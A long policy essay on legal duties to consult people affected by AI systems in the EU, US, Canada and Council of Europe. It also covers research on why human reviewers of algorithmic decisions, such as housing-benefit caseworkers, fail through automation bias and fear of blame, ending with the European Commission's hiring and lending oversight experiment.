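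The GDPR doesn't require anyone to publish the assessment, so the claimants might never learn that the city had considered consulting them and decided against it. A breach of Article 35 can lead to a fine of up to €10 million or 2 percent of worldwide turnover, although EU countries may exempt public authorities from fines.

The AI Act has its own assessment. The European Commission's *Article 27* requires one from public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and deployers that use AI to assess creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. An ordinary retailer that screens job applicants with AI doesn't need one, although recruitment is a high-risk use. The city does. Its assessment has to cover:

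- the process in which it will use the system
- how long and how often it will use it
- the groups likely to be affected
- the specific risks of harm to them
- how it will carry out human oversight
- what it will do if the risks materialise, including how it will handle complaints

The city then sends the results to the authority that supervises the AI market. The article doesn't require the city to consult any claimants. Consultation appears only in the European Commission's *Recital 96*, under which deployers "could involve", where appropriate, representatives of the groups likely to be affected, independent experts and civil society organisations. A recital can help a court interpret an article but can't create a duty by itself. An article in Parliament's 2023 draft would have required deployers other than small and medium-sized businesses to involve representatives of affected groups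 as far as possible and to allow six weeks for replies.

The July 2026 amendments let a deployer refer to its data protection assessment in its fundamental rights assessment, or copy in the relevant parts. This is a sensible way to save work, since both assessments cover the same program. But if the city decided in the first assessment that asking claimants for their views was inappropriate, it could leave their views out of the second too.

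### Full consultation

Consultation has a more exact meaning in EU labour law. Directive 2002/14/EC covers either companies with at least 50 employees or workplaces with at least 20, as each country chooses. When a decision is likely to change the organisation of work substantially, the employer must inform the employees' representatives in good time, meet them, and give a reasoned response to their opinion. The employer must aim to reach an agreement with them but keeps the final decision.

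In France, a company with at least 50 employees must consult its social and economic committee, an elected staff body, before it introduces new technology. The committee normally has one month to give an opinion, or two if it appoints an expert, and the employer pays 80 percent of the expert's fee. If the committee doesn't reply in time, its silence counts as a negative opinion. The employer may go ahead despite a negative opinion, but must wait until the committee has given its opinion or the deadline has passed.

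A Dutch works council has a right to advise on the introduction of important technology while its advice can still make a real difference. An employer that departs from the advice must explain why and wait a month, during which the council can appeal to the Enterprise Chamber, a specialised court in Amsterdam. The judges ask whether the employer could reasonably have reached its decision. The employer also needs the council's consent for rules on handling staff data and for systems that can monitor staff. Software that graded caseworkers would probably need the council's consent, whereas a program that scored only claimants might just need its advice.

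The Platform Work Directive (available on EUR-Lex, the EU's database of legislation) applies a stronger version of the GDPR's consultation rule to people who find work through apps. When a platform carries out a data protection assessment of its automated systems, Article 8 requires it to seek the views of the people who work through it and of their representatives. The GDPR requires consultation only "where appropriate". The platform must also give the finished assessment to the workers' representatives.

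Article 9 entitles those representatives to detailed information before a system goes into use, including the main parameters behind its decisions and their relative importance. Under Article 13, the platform must consult them on decisions likely to introduce such a system or change it substantially. The representatives can choose an expert to help them, and a platform with more than 250 workers in the country must pay for the expert if the cost is proportionate. After launch, the representatives take part in the regular evaluation under Article 10, where a union could ask how often human reviewers had reversed a suspension.

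These rights have gaps. If the workers have no representatives, the platform only has to inform them in writing. Article 8 requires the platform to seek the views of self-employed people too, but Article 13 doesn't cover them. This exclusion matters because the industry relies on freelancers. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) cites official figures that about 43 million people in the EU work through apps and that platforms wrongly classify one in five of them as independent contractors. A misclassified courier may have to establish that she is an employee before anyone has to consult her representatives. The directive helps her by presuming employment where the facts show that the platform directs and controls her work.

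For most couriers, these rights aren't yet in national law. *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery* (Stawiska, 2026, for EUobserver) reports that all but four countries missed the December deadline. *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (Haász, 2026), a Hungarian summary of that report, lists the four that met it as Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia. About ten others had finished public consultations or published work plans, and Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic had met parts of the directive. Simet and Bacciarelli, writing the day before the deadline, counted only three, leaving out Lithuania. They found that eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, hadn't published a draft.

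On the day of the deadline, the Commission urged governments to transpose the directive "swiftly, fully and effectively", according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026). Late countries risk fines from the EU's Court of Justice, which ordered Germany to pay €34 million in 2025 for its delay in transposing a directive on whistleblowers. Stawiska also reported that unions warned some governments plan to weaken existing labour law. The directive's recitals rule out using its implementation as a reason to reduce existing rights, but someone would have to enforce that in court.

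### Co-determination

Germany's Works Constitution Act goes further and requires the works council's agreement before an employer introduces or uses a technical device designed to monitor employees' behaviour or performance. The Federal Labour Court has long read "designed to" as "capable of", so the rule covers most software that records who did what and when. If the two sides can't agree, either can go to a conciliation committee with equal numbers from each side and a neutral chair. The committee's decision then replaces their agreement. The council can therefore delay a system and negotiate its terms, but it may not be able to stop it.

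Amendments in 2021 added provisions on AI. When a works council has to assess the introduction or use of AI, the law now presumes that it needs an expert, and the employer must pay for one. The employer must also inform and consult the council about plans to use AI in work processes. The council must consent to guidelines for selecting people for recruitment, transfer or dismissal, even if an AI system draws them up. Job applicants have no vote in the council but may benefit from its objections.

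Co-determination also affects how anyone can check whether caseworkers really review their files, because the logs that could show this also record their performance. A works council could insist that managers see only office-wide figures, or that nobody be disciplined over how often they override the program. Such terms might hide a careless reviewer, but they would also protect a careful one who often disagrees with the program.

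The Act also has limits. A works council exists only where the staff have elected one. Public authorities come under separate laws, which give staff councils similar but sometimes weaker rights. A council also answers to employees, so it might negotiate a review procedure that is comfortable for the caseworkers while the claimants, whose rent is at stake, take no part in the negotiation.

### Rules for governments' own systems

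For a short time, the US federal government had one of the clearest duties to consult people outside the workplace. *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a March 2024 memorandum from the White House Office of Management and Budget, applied to federal agencies' use of AI as a principal basis for decisions about matters such as housing, employment or access to benefits. Agencies "must consult affected communities" on such systems, to the extent consistent with other law and guidance. They also had to ask about the safeguards, including how people could opt out, and use the answers in their decisions. An agency that concluded from the feedback that a system would do more harm than good was not supposed to use it.

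Agencies had until 1 December 2024 to comply. Four months later, OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025) replaced the memorandum. OMB now requires agencies to give "end users and the public" an option to submit feedback, where appropriate. An agency that once had to approach the affected communities may now comply with an online form. The end users of a benefits program may be the officials who operate it, and claimants now fall under "the public". The suggested methods still include usability tests, calls for comments and public hearings, but no longer include outreach to federal employee groups and unions.

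Some of the 2024 approach remains. Agencies must still use the feedback to inform their decisions, and OMB presumes that AI used to decide benefit claims or detect benefit fraud needs the safeguards. An agency must stop using a system that doesn't comply. But small, short pilots are exempt, and an agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement that would seriously impede critical operations.

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making requires a federal department to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a scored questionnaire, and publish the results before an automated system goes live. The department reports whether it has consulted people inside and outside government, and its answers count towards a score for risk reduction. A department that gets at least 80 percent of the available points has its impact score reduced by 15 percent, which can mean lighter safeguards. Consultation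 adds points, but a department can make them up through its other answers.

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, offers the most detailed guidance on method. Its HUDERIA method, adopted in November 2024, assesses an AI system's effects on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. One of its four parts is a process for engaging stakeholders. The assessment team identifies who may be affected, considers how its own background limits what it sees, sets goals for the engagement and picks a suitable format. It then uses what it learns in the risk assessment and the plan for reducing harm. The method is voluntary. The related Framework Convention on AI is a treaty that binds the countries that ratify it, but it requires considering the perspectives of affected people only "where appropriate", the same qualification as in the GDPR.

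### A proper consultation, step by step

English courts have a general test for consultation by public bodies. It dates from a 1985 case about school closures, and the Supreme Court endorsed it in the Haringey case. The body must consult while its proposals are at a formative stage, give enough reasons for an intelligent response, allow adequate time, and conscientiously take the responses into account. The test also applies when a body consults voluntarily. The imaginary city could apply it to the housing-benefit program as follows.

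The city has a council of claimants, but its members may be people with spare time and steady incomes, while the program is most likely to misjudge people with irregular wages or complicated households. The city should therefore also invite a random sample of claimants, pay them for their time, and consult the local advice centres that handle appeals. It should consult its caseworkers separately, because their interests differ from the claimants'.

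The right time to consult the people affected is before the city signs the contract. After that, the company has fixed much of the design and the city would lose money by withdrawing. A second round makes sense once the city has tried the program on old claims, because people can then respond to results.

**Sharing documents and paying for expert help.** Claimants need a plain description of the program and its data, the draft impact assessment, the realistic alternatives and the plan for human review. Most of all, they need the results of the trial. Suppose the program flagged 800 of 10,000 old claims, and 500 of those were correct claims that it had wrongly flagged. The claimants could then ask who would catch those 500 mistakes. Reviewing all 800 files would take 20 hours of staff time at ninety seconds each, or 200 hours at fifteen minutes each. Few people can judge such a trial unaided,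 so the city should pay for an expert whom the claimants choose.

The consultation should let claimants argue against using the program at all, and propose changes to the threshold, the data or the human review. For the review, they might ask for a minimum time per file, a telephone call before any refusal, a rule that the caseworker forms her own view before she sees the score, or a check of a sample of low-scoring claims for underpayments. If a statute or a budget has already settled some point, the city should tell them so.

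The city should publish a written reply to the main objections before it decides, stating what it has changed and giving reasons where it has changed nothing. A general statement that it has "carefully considered all views" would not answer a claimant who asked about the 500.

If the city skips a step, someone outside the city government needs the power to delay the launch or make the city start again. In England, a court can quash a decision that followed an unlawful consultation. Without a sanction like this, a busy department can treat the earlier steps as optional.

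No law described above guarantees a housing-benefit claimant all of these steps by statute.

| Rule | Whom the deployer must ask | Documents and expert help | Answer to their views | If the deployer fails in its duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 26(7) | Nobody; it must inform workers and their representatives beforehand | A notice | None | Possible fine |
| AI Act, Article 27 and recital 96 | Nobody; it may involve affected groups | None guaranteed | None | Possible enforcement if it makes no assessment, but not for leaving people out |
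| GDPR, Article 35(9) | Affected people or their representatives, where appropriate | None specified | Reasons on file, according to guidelines | Complaint or possible fine |
| Platform Work Directive | People working through the platform, on the data protection assessment; employees' representatives, on new systems and major changes | The assessment and details of the system; an expert, at the platform's expense if it has over 250 workers | Reasoned response to employees' representatives | Penalties and remedies under national law |
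| French works council law | The elected committee | Written information; an expert, 80 percent at the employer's expense | Reasoned response | A court can suspend the project |
| Dutch works council law | The works council, for advice or consent | Written information; an expert, normally at the employer's expense | Written reasons and a one-month wait if the employer rejects the advice | Appeal to a court; the council can have a decision without required consent annulled |
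| German Works Constitution Act | The works council, for consent | Information; an expert on AI at the employer's expense | Agreement or a binding ruling | A court can stop the use |
| US memorandum of 2025 | End users and the public may submit feedback, where appropriate | None specified | None, but feedback must inform decisions | The agency must stop using the system |

Workers get documents, an expert and a reasoned answer because labour law had set up institutions for consulting them long before employers used AI. Legislators only had to add automated systems to the list of subjects for consultation. Claimants have no comparable institution, and the EU's data protection and AI laws didn't create one.

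### The case for weak duties

A proper consultation costs money and takes time. The city might spend months on its two rounds, and if the program does pay honest claimants faster, they wait longer for that improvement. A small employer that buys a standard scheduling tool can't commission an expert for every update. Under the EU's Platform Work Directive, governments should avoid unnecessary burdens on small businesses, and only larger platforms must pay for experts.

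These are good reasons to require less consultation when less is at stake, but poor reasons to drop the requirement when the stakes are high. A city that scores every housing-benefit claim can afford to ask some of the people it scores. It may also save money if they point out a fault, such as the late payslips, before the program has refused hundreds of people. The directive's threshold determines who pays for the expert, and smaller platforms must still consult.

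Secrecy is a more serious problem in fraud detection. If the city published every factor that raises a score, a dishonest claimant could adjust her form to avoid them, and the company would object to revealing its methods to competitors. But claimants don't need the exact formula to discuss error rates, the sources of data, or how long a caseworker spends on each file. For fraud and law enforcement, OMB's 2024 memorandum let agencies consult a representative group when consulting the targeted individual was impractical. EU labour law similarly lets an employer show representatives sensitive documents in confidence, and withhold them only if disclosure would seriously harm the business.

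The hardest objection to a duty to consult is that nobody clearly speaks for the people affected. Employees can elect a works council, but housing-benefit claimants come and go, have little in common beyond a low income, and have never voted for the charity that claims to represent them. Future job applicants don't yet know they will apply. A strong duty to consult could give influence to whichever organisation is best at answering consultations, and it would be hard to justify giving a veto to a group that no claimant chose.

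This is a convincing argument against giving such groups co-determination, but a much less convincing one against consulting them, because the city still makes the decision and can compare a charity's opinion with those of a random sample of claimants. The present duties also leave more room to avoid consultation than these objections justify. "Where appropriate" lets the deployer make the first judgment, although it would have to do the work of consulting and may not like the answer. A legislator worried about fraud could instead exempt only the details of fraud detection, and one worried about small firms could set a size threshold.

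## Why reviewers may fail: the theory

Laws that require human review assume that a competent person with enough authority will notice when software is wrong. Psychologists had reasons to doubt this long before the GDPR or the AI Act.

### Checking a machine that does better

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) discusses industrial plants where computers had taken over routine control. Managers install an automatic system because it does the job better than the operator, then ask the operator to check that it is working. If engineers can fully specify a decision, a computer makes it faster and takes more factors into account than a person can, so nobody can verify its decisions in real time, and the operator can only judge whether they seem acceptable. But if managers installed the computer because human judgment wasn't good enough, that judgment is a poor test of the computer. Bainbridge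 concluded that the human monitor "has been given an impossible task".

The argument only partly applies to the imaginary city, where a caseworker can phone the claimant and ask for a payslip that the program never had. Her task is nearly impossible only if she works from the same data as the program and has to weigh them better than it does.

A reviewer could also ignore the score and decide every claim from scratch, but then the program would save no work. Bainbridge cites a 1980 study in which computer assistance made performance worse, because the operators made the decisions anyway and had to check the computer as well.

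### Attention and skill

Automation bias can lead to errors of commission and errors of omission (Green, 2022, *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*). A caseworker makes an error of commission if she signs a program's refusal even though a letter in the file contradicts it, and an error of omission if she overlooks a problem because the program raised no alert.

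According to the research Bainbridge drew on, even a highly motivated person can't keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour if little happens on it. A caseworker has something to do on every file, but the program's mistakes may still be rare. If she reviews forty files an hour, they will contain about four mistakes an hour when one recommendation in ten is wrong, but only one about every 25 hours when one in a thousand is. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) cites evidence that human inspectors miss a disproportionate share of rare targets, and an analysis by Bastani and Cachon finding that it costs more to keep supervisors vigilant as an AI system becomes more accurate.

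*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) points out that it is rational to turn to other work when a system rarely fails. Inattention of this kind therefore needn't be laziness. If nothing bad happens for a while, reviewers can develop what psychologists call "learned carelessness". A reviewer who sees a score of 82 before she opens the file is also more likely to notice details that fit a high score.

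Making reviewers record something doesn't guarantee that they think about it. Plant managers used to make operators keep a log, and Bainbridge observed that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. A caseworker can tick a box marked "I have considered all the evidence" in the same way.

Skills also fade without practice. People recall knowledge more easily if they use it often, and they build it up by acting and seeing the results. Bainbridge worried that early automated plants relied on operators who had once run them by hand, and that later generations wouldn't have those skills. Benefit offices face the same problem once the caseworkers who used to assess claims by hand retire.

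Reviewers also get little feedback. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) objects to the phrase "human in the loop" partly because a control loop sends information back to where it started, and most decision systems don't. Unless a claimant appeals, the caseworker may never learn that she refused an honest person. Bainbridge suspected that the most successful automated systems might need the greatest investment in training, because people rarely have to step in. A city that bought its program to save on staff is unlikely to pay for that training.

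### Blame

A reviewer may spot a mistake and still let it stand. The EDPS notes that people may hesitate to override a system for fear of the consequences if it later turns out to have been right. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (2022) models this fear formally. A person who errs by going against the recommendation faces an extra personal penalty, for example because an override might trigger an audit. People in the model follow recommendations too often.

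Suppose, as a simplification, that a caseworker considers a wrongful refusal and a wrongful payment equally bad. She should then override a recommended refusal whenever she thinks it is more likely wrong than right. But if a mistake after an override would be three times as bad for her as a mistake made by following the program, she will override only when she is more than 75 percent sure that the refusal is wrong. She will therefore deny payment to claimants even when she thinks the refusal is 60 or 70 percent likely to be wrong.

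Sterz and colleagues warn that a duty to file a report after each override could discourage reviewers from overriding. But *Computer Says No* (2021) cites research in which people who felt accountable examined decisions more thoroughly and relied less on automation. Both can be true, because a caseworker who has to justify every decision has a reason to read the files, while one who has to justify only her overrides has a reason to avoid overriding.

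Overseers can also take the blame for failures they could hardly have prevented. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) develops this idea through two accidents. One was at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, where operators shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor. Early news reports blamed human error, but the control room had no direct indicator of a crucial water level, and managers had ignored recurring trouble with a filter.

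In 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France Flight 447 and the autopilot disconnected, leaving the pilots to fly the plane. They raised the nose when they needed to lower it, and all 228 people on board died. The two junior pilots had spent most of their flying hours in aircraft that pilots mainly monitor. American news coverage focused on the crew, although Airbus already knew about the problem with the sensors and had begun replacing them on other planes. Elish argues that automation had spread control among pilots, designers and managers while responsibility stayed with the pilots.

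She also gives a counterexample, the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The press blamed the computer. The accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer. Wrong benefit decisions also tend to come to light slowly, so caseworkers may be less likely than pilots to be blamed publicly. But their managers could still blame them as individual complaints come in.

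Elish studied public perceptions of famous accidents, and her cases can't show how often overseers are blamed unfairly. Overseers themselves may feel less responsible when they lack control. In *Don't blame me* (2026), an experiment about a drone crash, participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash.

### When review improves accuracy

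Suppose a program answers yes or no and gets a share *e* of its answers wrong. An overseer reviews them all. She corrects a wrong answer with probability *h* and spoils a right one with probability *f*. With only two possible answers, changing a wrong one always makes it right, and changing a right one always makes it wrong. The change in accuracy is therefore:

net gain = *e* × *h* − (1 − *e*) × *f*

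If a program makes 1,000 decisions with an error rate (*e*) of 10 percent, it gets 100 wrong and 900 right. An overseer who corrects 30 percent of the wrong answers (*h*) and wrongly changes 5 percent of the right ones (*f*) fixes 30 decisions but introduces 45 new errors. Accuracy falls from 90 percent to 88.5 percent. To avoid lowering accuracy, she would have to wrongly change no more than about 3.3 percent of the right answers.

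This overseer overrides 75 decisions, 30 of them correctly. In a yes-or-no decision, review improves accuracy only if more than half of the overrides are correct.

The more accurate a program is, the harder it is for an overseer to improve on its decisions, which is Bainbridge's irony. To break even when the program's error rate is 10 percent, she must be nine times as likely to change a wrong answer as a right one. At 2 percent she must be 49 times as likely, so if she wrongly changes 1 percent of right answers, she has to correct 49 percent of wrong ones.

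The relevant error rate is the one among the files she reviews. In the city's imagined trial, 500 of the 800 flags were wrong, so *e* among the flagged files is 62.5 percent. The same overseer would clear 150 correct claims and wrongly clear 15 of the other 300 files, a net gain of 135 correct decisions. Reviewing refusals can therefore be well worth doing even if reviewing every output would do harm.

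The formula also gives every error the same weight. Gaube and colleagues instead judge oversight by how much it reduces both the likelihood and the severity of harm. If the 1,000 decisions were all recommended refusals, the overseer would prevent 30 wrongful refusals but cause 45 wrongful payments. That would reduce total harm if a wrongful refusal did more than one and a half times as much harm as a wrongful payment, which is plausible when a family could lose its home.

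Checking takes time as well. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), researchers told an AI reviewer that checking a whole financial statement took 27 minutes and that missing an error meant losing ten hours. On those figures, a full check saves time only if more than 4.5 percent of statements contain an error. The reviewer nearly always checked everything or nothing, and switched between the two near that error rate. The test involved no people, but a manager who sets caseloads faces the same calculation.

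A person's *h* and *f* can also change with circumstances. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) models judges who respond more to recommendations when they see them often, and decision-makers who respond less once they reach the limit of their capacity. Suspicion tends to raise both *h* and *f*. If a warning raised *h* from 30 to 40 percent and *f* from 5 to 8 percent, the overseer would catch more mistakes, but the loss would grow from 1.5 to 3.2 points.

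A percentage also doesn't show the number of errors. *Flow-by-Flow* gives the example of an agency where AI triples the number of applications while better screening halves the error rate. Harmful approvals then rise by half, although each review is more accurate. Finally, the formula assigns no value to a claimant's chance to be heard.

### Green's case against oversight rules

Green surveyed 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restricted solely automated decisions, fourteen stressed human discretion, and seven required human involvement to be "meaningful". He argues that all three approaches have two flaws. First, most of the evidence he reviews suggests that people can't reliably do what the policies require. Second, the policies therefore make flawed systems look safe and shift responsibility from the leaders who chose a system to the staff who operate it.

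One of Green's examples is *State v. Loomis* (2016), in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS at sentencing. COMPAS is a commercial score that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again. The court relied on judges to use their discretion, and upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed it without the score. Green finds this circular, because the score is useful only if it changes some sentences, and then it has to be good enough to justify those changes.

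In another example, Detroit police arrested a Black man after a false facial recognition match. The police chief blamed sloppy investigative work, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96 percent of the time. Green thinks the chief and the vendors were more responsible than the officers who used the system. He adds that perfect reviewers wouldn't solve every problem, because some systems would be unjust even if they were accurate. Good oversight might make such a system harder to oppose.

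The argument that oversight rules give agencies cover is plausible, but these examples don't prove that the rules caused anyone to adopt a bad system. Detroit might have bought facial recognition without any promise of human review. Wilson and colleagues extend the argument to marketing, comparing vague assurances about a "human in the loop" to greenwashing. They advise asking what effect the human has and whether there is evidence of it.

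Green would have agencies answer that question before they adopt a system. In the first stage of his proposal, an agency must justify in writing why it should use the algorithm at all. The proposal would ban some uses outright. For the rest, the agency would consider how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. If the decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy, people should decide alone. If it needs little and the algorithm is trustworthy, the algorithm can do most of the deciding. In the mixed cases, people decide by default, and the agency may add the algorithm only if research shows that it helps.

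If people are to oversee the algorithm, the agency would also have to show that they can. Researchers would test this oversight in a laboratory, first with laypeople and then with practitioners, and the agency would have to plan how to monitor it after launch. In the second stage, the agency would publish its justification and wait for approval by the public or a democratically accountable body. At the local level, Green's model is an ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to get the council's approval, after a public meeting, before they use surveillance technology.

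This puts the burden of proof on the organisation that wants the system and has the means to test it. But it also favours whatever the agency does now. Green cites evidence that algorithms can predict more accurately and fairly than officials, so claimants could suffer while the agency waits for approval to use a better process. An agency should therefore have to compare its proposal with the present error rate as well as with an ideal. Democratic approval also has a weakness, since an elected council might readily accept a program that saves taxpayers money at the expense of a small group of claimants.

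### What effective oversight would need

Sterz and colleagues accept that oversight often fails and ask what would make it work. In their definition, an overseer is effective if and only if she meets four conditions:

- **Causal power:** she can make a real difference to the system or its effects. A stop button that doesn't work gives her none.
- **Epistemic access:** she knows enough about her situation, including the risk and how to reduce it. She doesn't need perfect knowledge.
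- **Self-control:** she can choose a course of action and carry it out, which she may be unable to do if she is exhausted or the work is too dull to hold anyone's attention.
- **Fitting intentions:** she wants to reduce the risk, while giving suitable weight to other interests.

They hold that the first three also make a person morally responsible. This makes Elish's complaint precise, because an organisation that blames an overseer who lacked one of them is blaming someone who wasn't morally responsible.

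The conditions also help identify why oversight fails. Loss of skill reduces epistemic access, so giving a reviewer more authority won't fix it. A recruiter who must both invite the most promising candidates and prevent unfairness has conflicting roles, which may distort her intentions however well she understands the software. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) suggests that satisfying work can encourage fitting intentions, though it can't stop someone who means harm.

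These conditions don't refute Green's argument. Someone who knows about a risk and is able and willing to prevent it will usually do so. The dispute is over how often real overseers can know enough. Sterz and colleagues also leave open how effective oversight must be for a given use.

#### Reasons to keep a human anyway

A human reviewer can be worth keeping even if they don't make decisions more accurate. Many public decisions involve conflicting goals, and Green accepts that such decisions need someone who can weigh individual circumstances. A caseworker who gives a grieving claimant another month to find her documents is responding to her situation, not correcting a prediction. *The ironies of human factors* (2025), a reply to Bainbridge's tradition, argues that engineers treat variation in human performance as a liability when it is also an indispensable asset.

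Another reason to keep an overseer is as insurance against faults in the program. Suppose a faulty update raised the program's error rate from 10 to 40 percent. The overseer in the first example, with *h* and *f* unchanged, would then raise accuracy by 9 percentage points instead of lowering it by 1.5. But keeping her would improve overall accuracy only if the program had this fault more than a seventh of the time. She might also have become inattentive by the time the fault appeared. Someone who monitors overall error rates could probably detect it sooner and at less cost.

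Banks (2026), in *Humans-around-the-loop*, focuses on reviewers' relationships rather than on the individual reviewer. She draws on research by Pakarinen and Huising, who see expertise as something people produce by working with others. On this view, oversight depends on how professionals deal with one another, with developers and with the people their decisions affect. Banks fears that a precise-looking score or a fluent answer will discourage professionals from asking colleagues for advice.

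In the city, a caseworker might learn about late payslips from a claimant, compare notes with a colleague and get the company to fix the program. None of this would happen if she worked through files alone at ninety seconds each. The essay does not test its theory, and colleagues can also reinforce each other's mistakes. But the theory explains why a competent person might oversee a system well in one office and badly in another.

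### Awareness as a legal duty

Article 14 of the AI Act reflects only a small part of this theory. It requires providers to enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) say they believe it is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias. They argue that it will be hard to apply and enforce.

Their first objection is that the duty falls on the wrong organisation, or at least on only one of those that should bear it. The provider designs the screen and writes the instructions, but the deployer controls workload, training and the working environment. The deployer's own duty under Article 26 partly answers this objection. Although the article doesn't mention automation bias, Laux and Ruschemeier think courts could plausibly read the duty as including awareness of it.

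Proof is a bigger difficulty, because awareness is a state of mind and it is rarely possible to tell from one bad decision whether automation bias caused it. A caseworker may have approved a wrongful refusal because of automation bias, a misleading file or a misread date. Researchers normally detect the bias through experiments with many decisions, and recreating an office's working conditions for a lawsuit would be slow and expensive.

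It can also be unclear what the unbiased decision would have been. Suppose ten men and ten women apply for a job, and the software selects four men and three women for interview. The women's selection rate is 75 percent of the men's, below the provider's own fairness standard of 80 percent. The employer might still judge the selection fair, and EU discrimination law depends more on context than on such ratios. It is therefore unclear whether an overseer who accepted the list made a mistake.

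Laux and Ruschemeier are right that all this makes individual cases hard to prove, though less so in some fields. Bank records can often show whether the program was wrong about a claimant's income. A regulator who examines a whole office has more evidence than a court with a single file. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that experts could check the time stamps of decisions for signs of inattention.

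A regulator can easily check whether the provider put a warning about automation bias in the manual. But Green cites research in which the bias persisted even after training and explicit instructions to verify the system, so a provider could comply by including the warning and still protect nobody. Bauer (2026) argues in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* that oversight in general has a similar problem, because outsiders can see that a deployer assigned and trained someone to oversee the system, but not whether she could catch a mistake.

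Laux and Ruschemeier read Article 14 as demanding measures that work, since it requires oversight to be effective. They want the technical standards that will accompany the Act to refer to the current state of research, perhaps with a checklist of causes and remedies. They also note that Article 14 mentions only the tendency to trust a system too much, not the opposite tendency to reject good advice. A provider could respond by designing its product to make overseers more suspicious. A legislator who puts human autonomy first might accept that, but it would harm people when overseers wrongly overrode correct decisions about them.

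## What controlled experiments show

Experiments have found that reviewers accept bad advice from software and also reject good advice. Researchers can measure both mistakes because they know the right answers and choose what advice each person sees. In a benefits office, a caseworker who agrees with the software may have checked the file carefully, been swayed by the software's score, or never opened the file. An experimenter can measure the score's effect by showing the same file to one group with the score and to another without it, then comparing their decisions.

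### The European Commission's hiring and lending experiment

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether human reviewers stop a program from discriminating (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, 2024). In the summer of 2023, the researchers recruited 1,411 hiring and banking professionals in Italy and Germany, more than half of whom already used decision support at work.

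The applicants were 528 members of the public who had done two short tasks earlier that year. In one, they added up as many sets of four numbers as they could in five minutes, completing 61 on average. In the other, they imagined receiving a loan of 100 points that an investment turned into 300, and chose to pay back 108 points on average. The professionals later had to pick applicants who were good at sums, as a stand-in for hiring, or who repaid a lot, as a stand-in for lending.

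The researchers used these results to train programs that predicted who would do well. The "fair" version used age, education, income and an interview score from a questionnaire about motivation and self-confidence. The "generic" version also used gender and nationality. It favoured men strongly and Germans to a lesser extent, preferences that came from the data and that nobody had programmed. It was about 91 percent accurate, compared with 85 percent for the fair version, but the researchers didn't check either figure on a separate set of people.

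Each professional first stated which characteristics mattered to them and which type of applicant they preferred. They then made twelve choices, each between two applicants. A random 460 of them saw only the applicants' profiles, while 474 also saw grades from the fair program and 477 also saw grades from the generic one. The grades covered each characteristic and the applicant overall. The professionals earned money according to how well one of their chosen applicants had done.

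The researchers also told each group which kind of program it had. The generic group was told that its program took account of gender and nationality, and that relying on it could lead them to discriminate. The other group was told that its program minimised the influence of both. The Commission's short summary, EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), leaves out this disclosure, which changes the meaning of the result because these reviewers had been warned about the bias and didn't have to discover it themselves.

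#### Effects on gender and nationality bias

The professionals largely disregarded the program's ratings. Even when it rated one applicant two grades above the other, they chose the higher-rated applicant only about 55 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance. They followed the fair program no more often than the generic one, contrary to what the researchers had expected.

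The programs still changed which applicants were selected. The researchers estimated how much an applicant's gender or nationality affected the chance of selection when other characteristics were equal. Professionals without a program favoured women and Germans. Those with the fair program showed no preference for women. According to the 2024 paper, the generic program led professionals to favour men instead and made them less likely to select Italians.

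The team's longer report, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), is less consistent about gender. Its summary repeats the finding of a bias against women, but its detailed analysis concludes that both programs reduced the bias against men, and finds the reversal among male professionals. The generic program clearly moved choices towards men, but it is less certain that it moved them past equality in the group as a whole.

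The results for nationality are clearer. Italian professionals had not discriminated by nationality on their own, but they chose fewer Italians once the generic program graded Germans higher. German professionals still preferred Germans when they used the fair program, although it ignored nationality.

A program can influence outcomes substantially even when reviewers reject its advice nearly half the time. Suppose that reviewers choose between a man and a woman in each of 1,000 pairs, and the program always recommends the man. If the advice raises his chance of being chosen from 47 to 53 percent, 60 women lose a job because of the program. Reviewers still reject the advice 470 times, and an auditor who saw that override rate of 47 percent might conclude that they were thinking for themselves.

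The professionals' overrides did not make their choices more accurate either. The table compares how the applicants they chose performed with how those the program recommended would have performed.

| Average result | No program | Fair program | Generic program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points repaid by applicants the bankers chose | 109.1 | 107.2 | 109.8 |
| Points repaid by applicants the program recommended | – | 114.9 | 119.8 |
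| Correct sums by applicants the recruiters chose | 59.1 | 59.9 | 59.9 |
| Correct sums by applicants the program recommended | – | 61.2 | 64.8 |

Without a program, the professionals did no better than chance, and having one didn't help. Recruiters don't normally predict who can add numbers quickly, so this is weak evidence of how skilled they are at their own jobs. The experiment therefore tested oversight by people who were worse at the task than the program.

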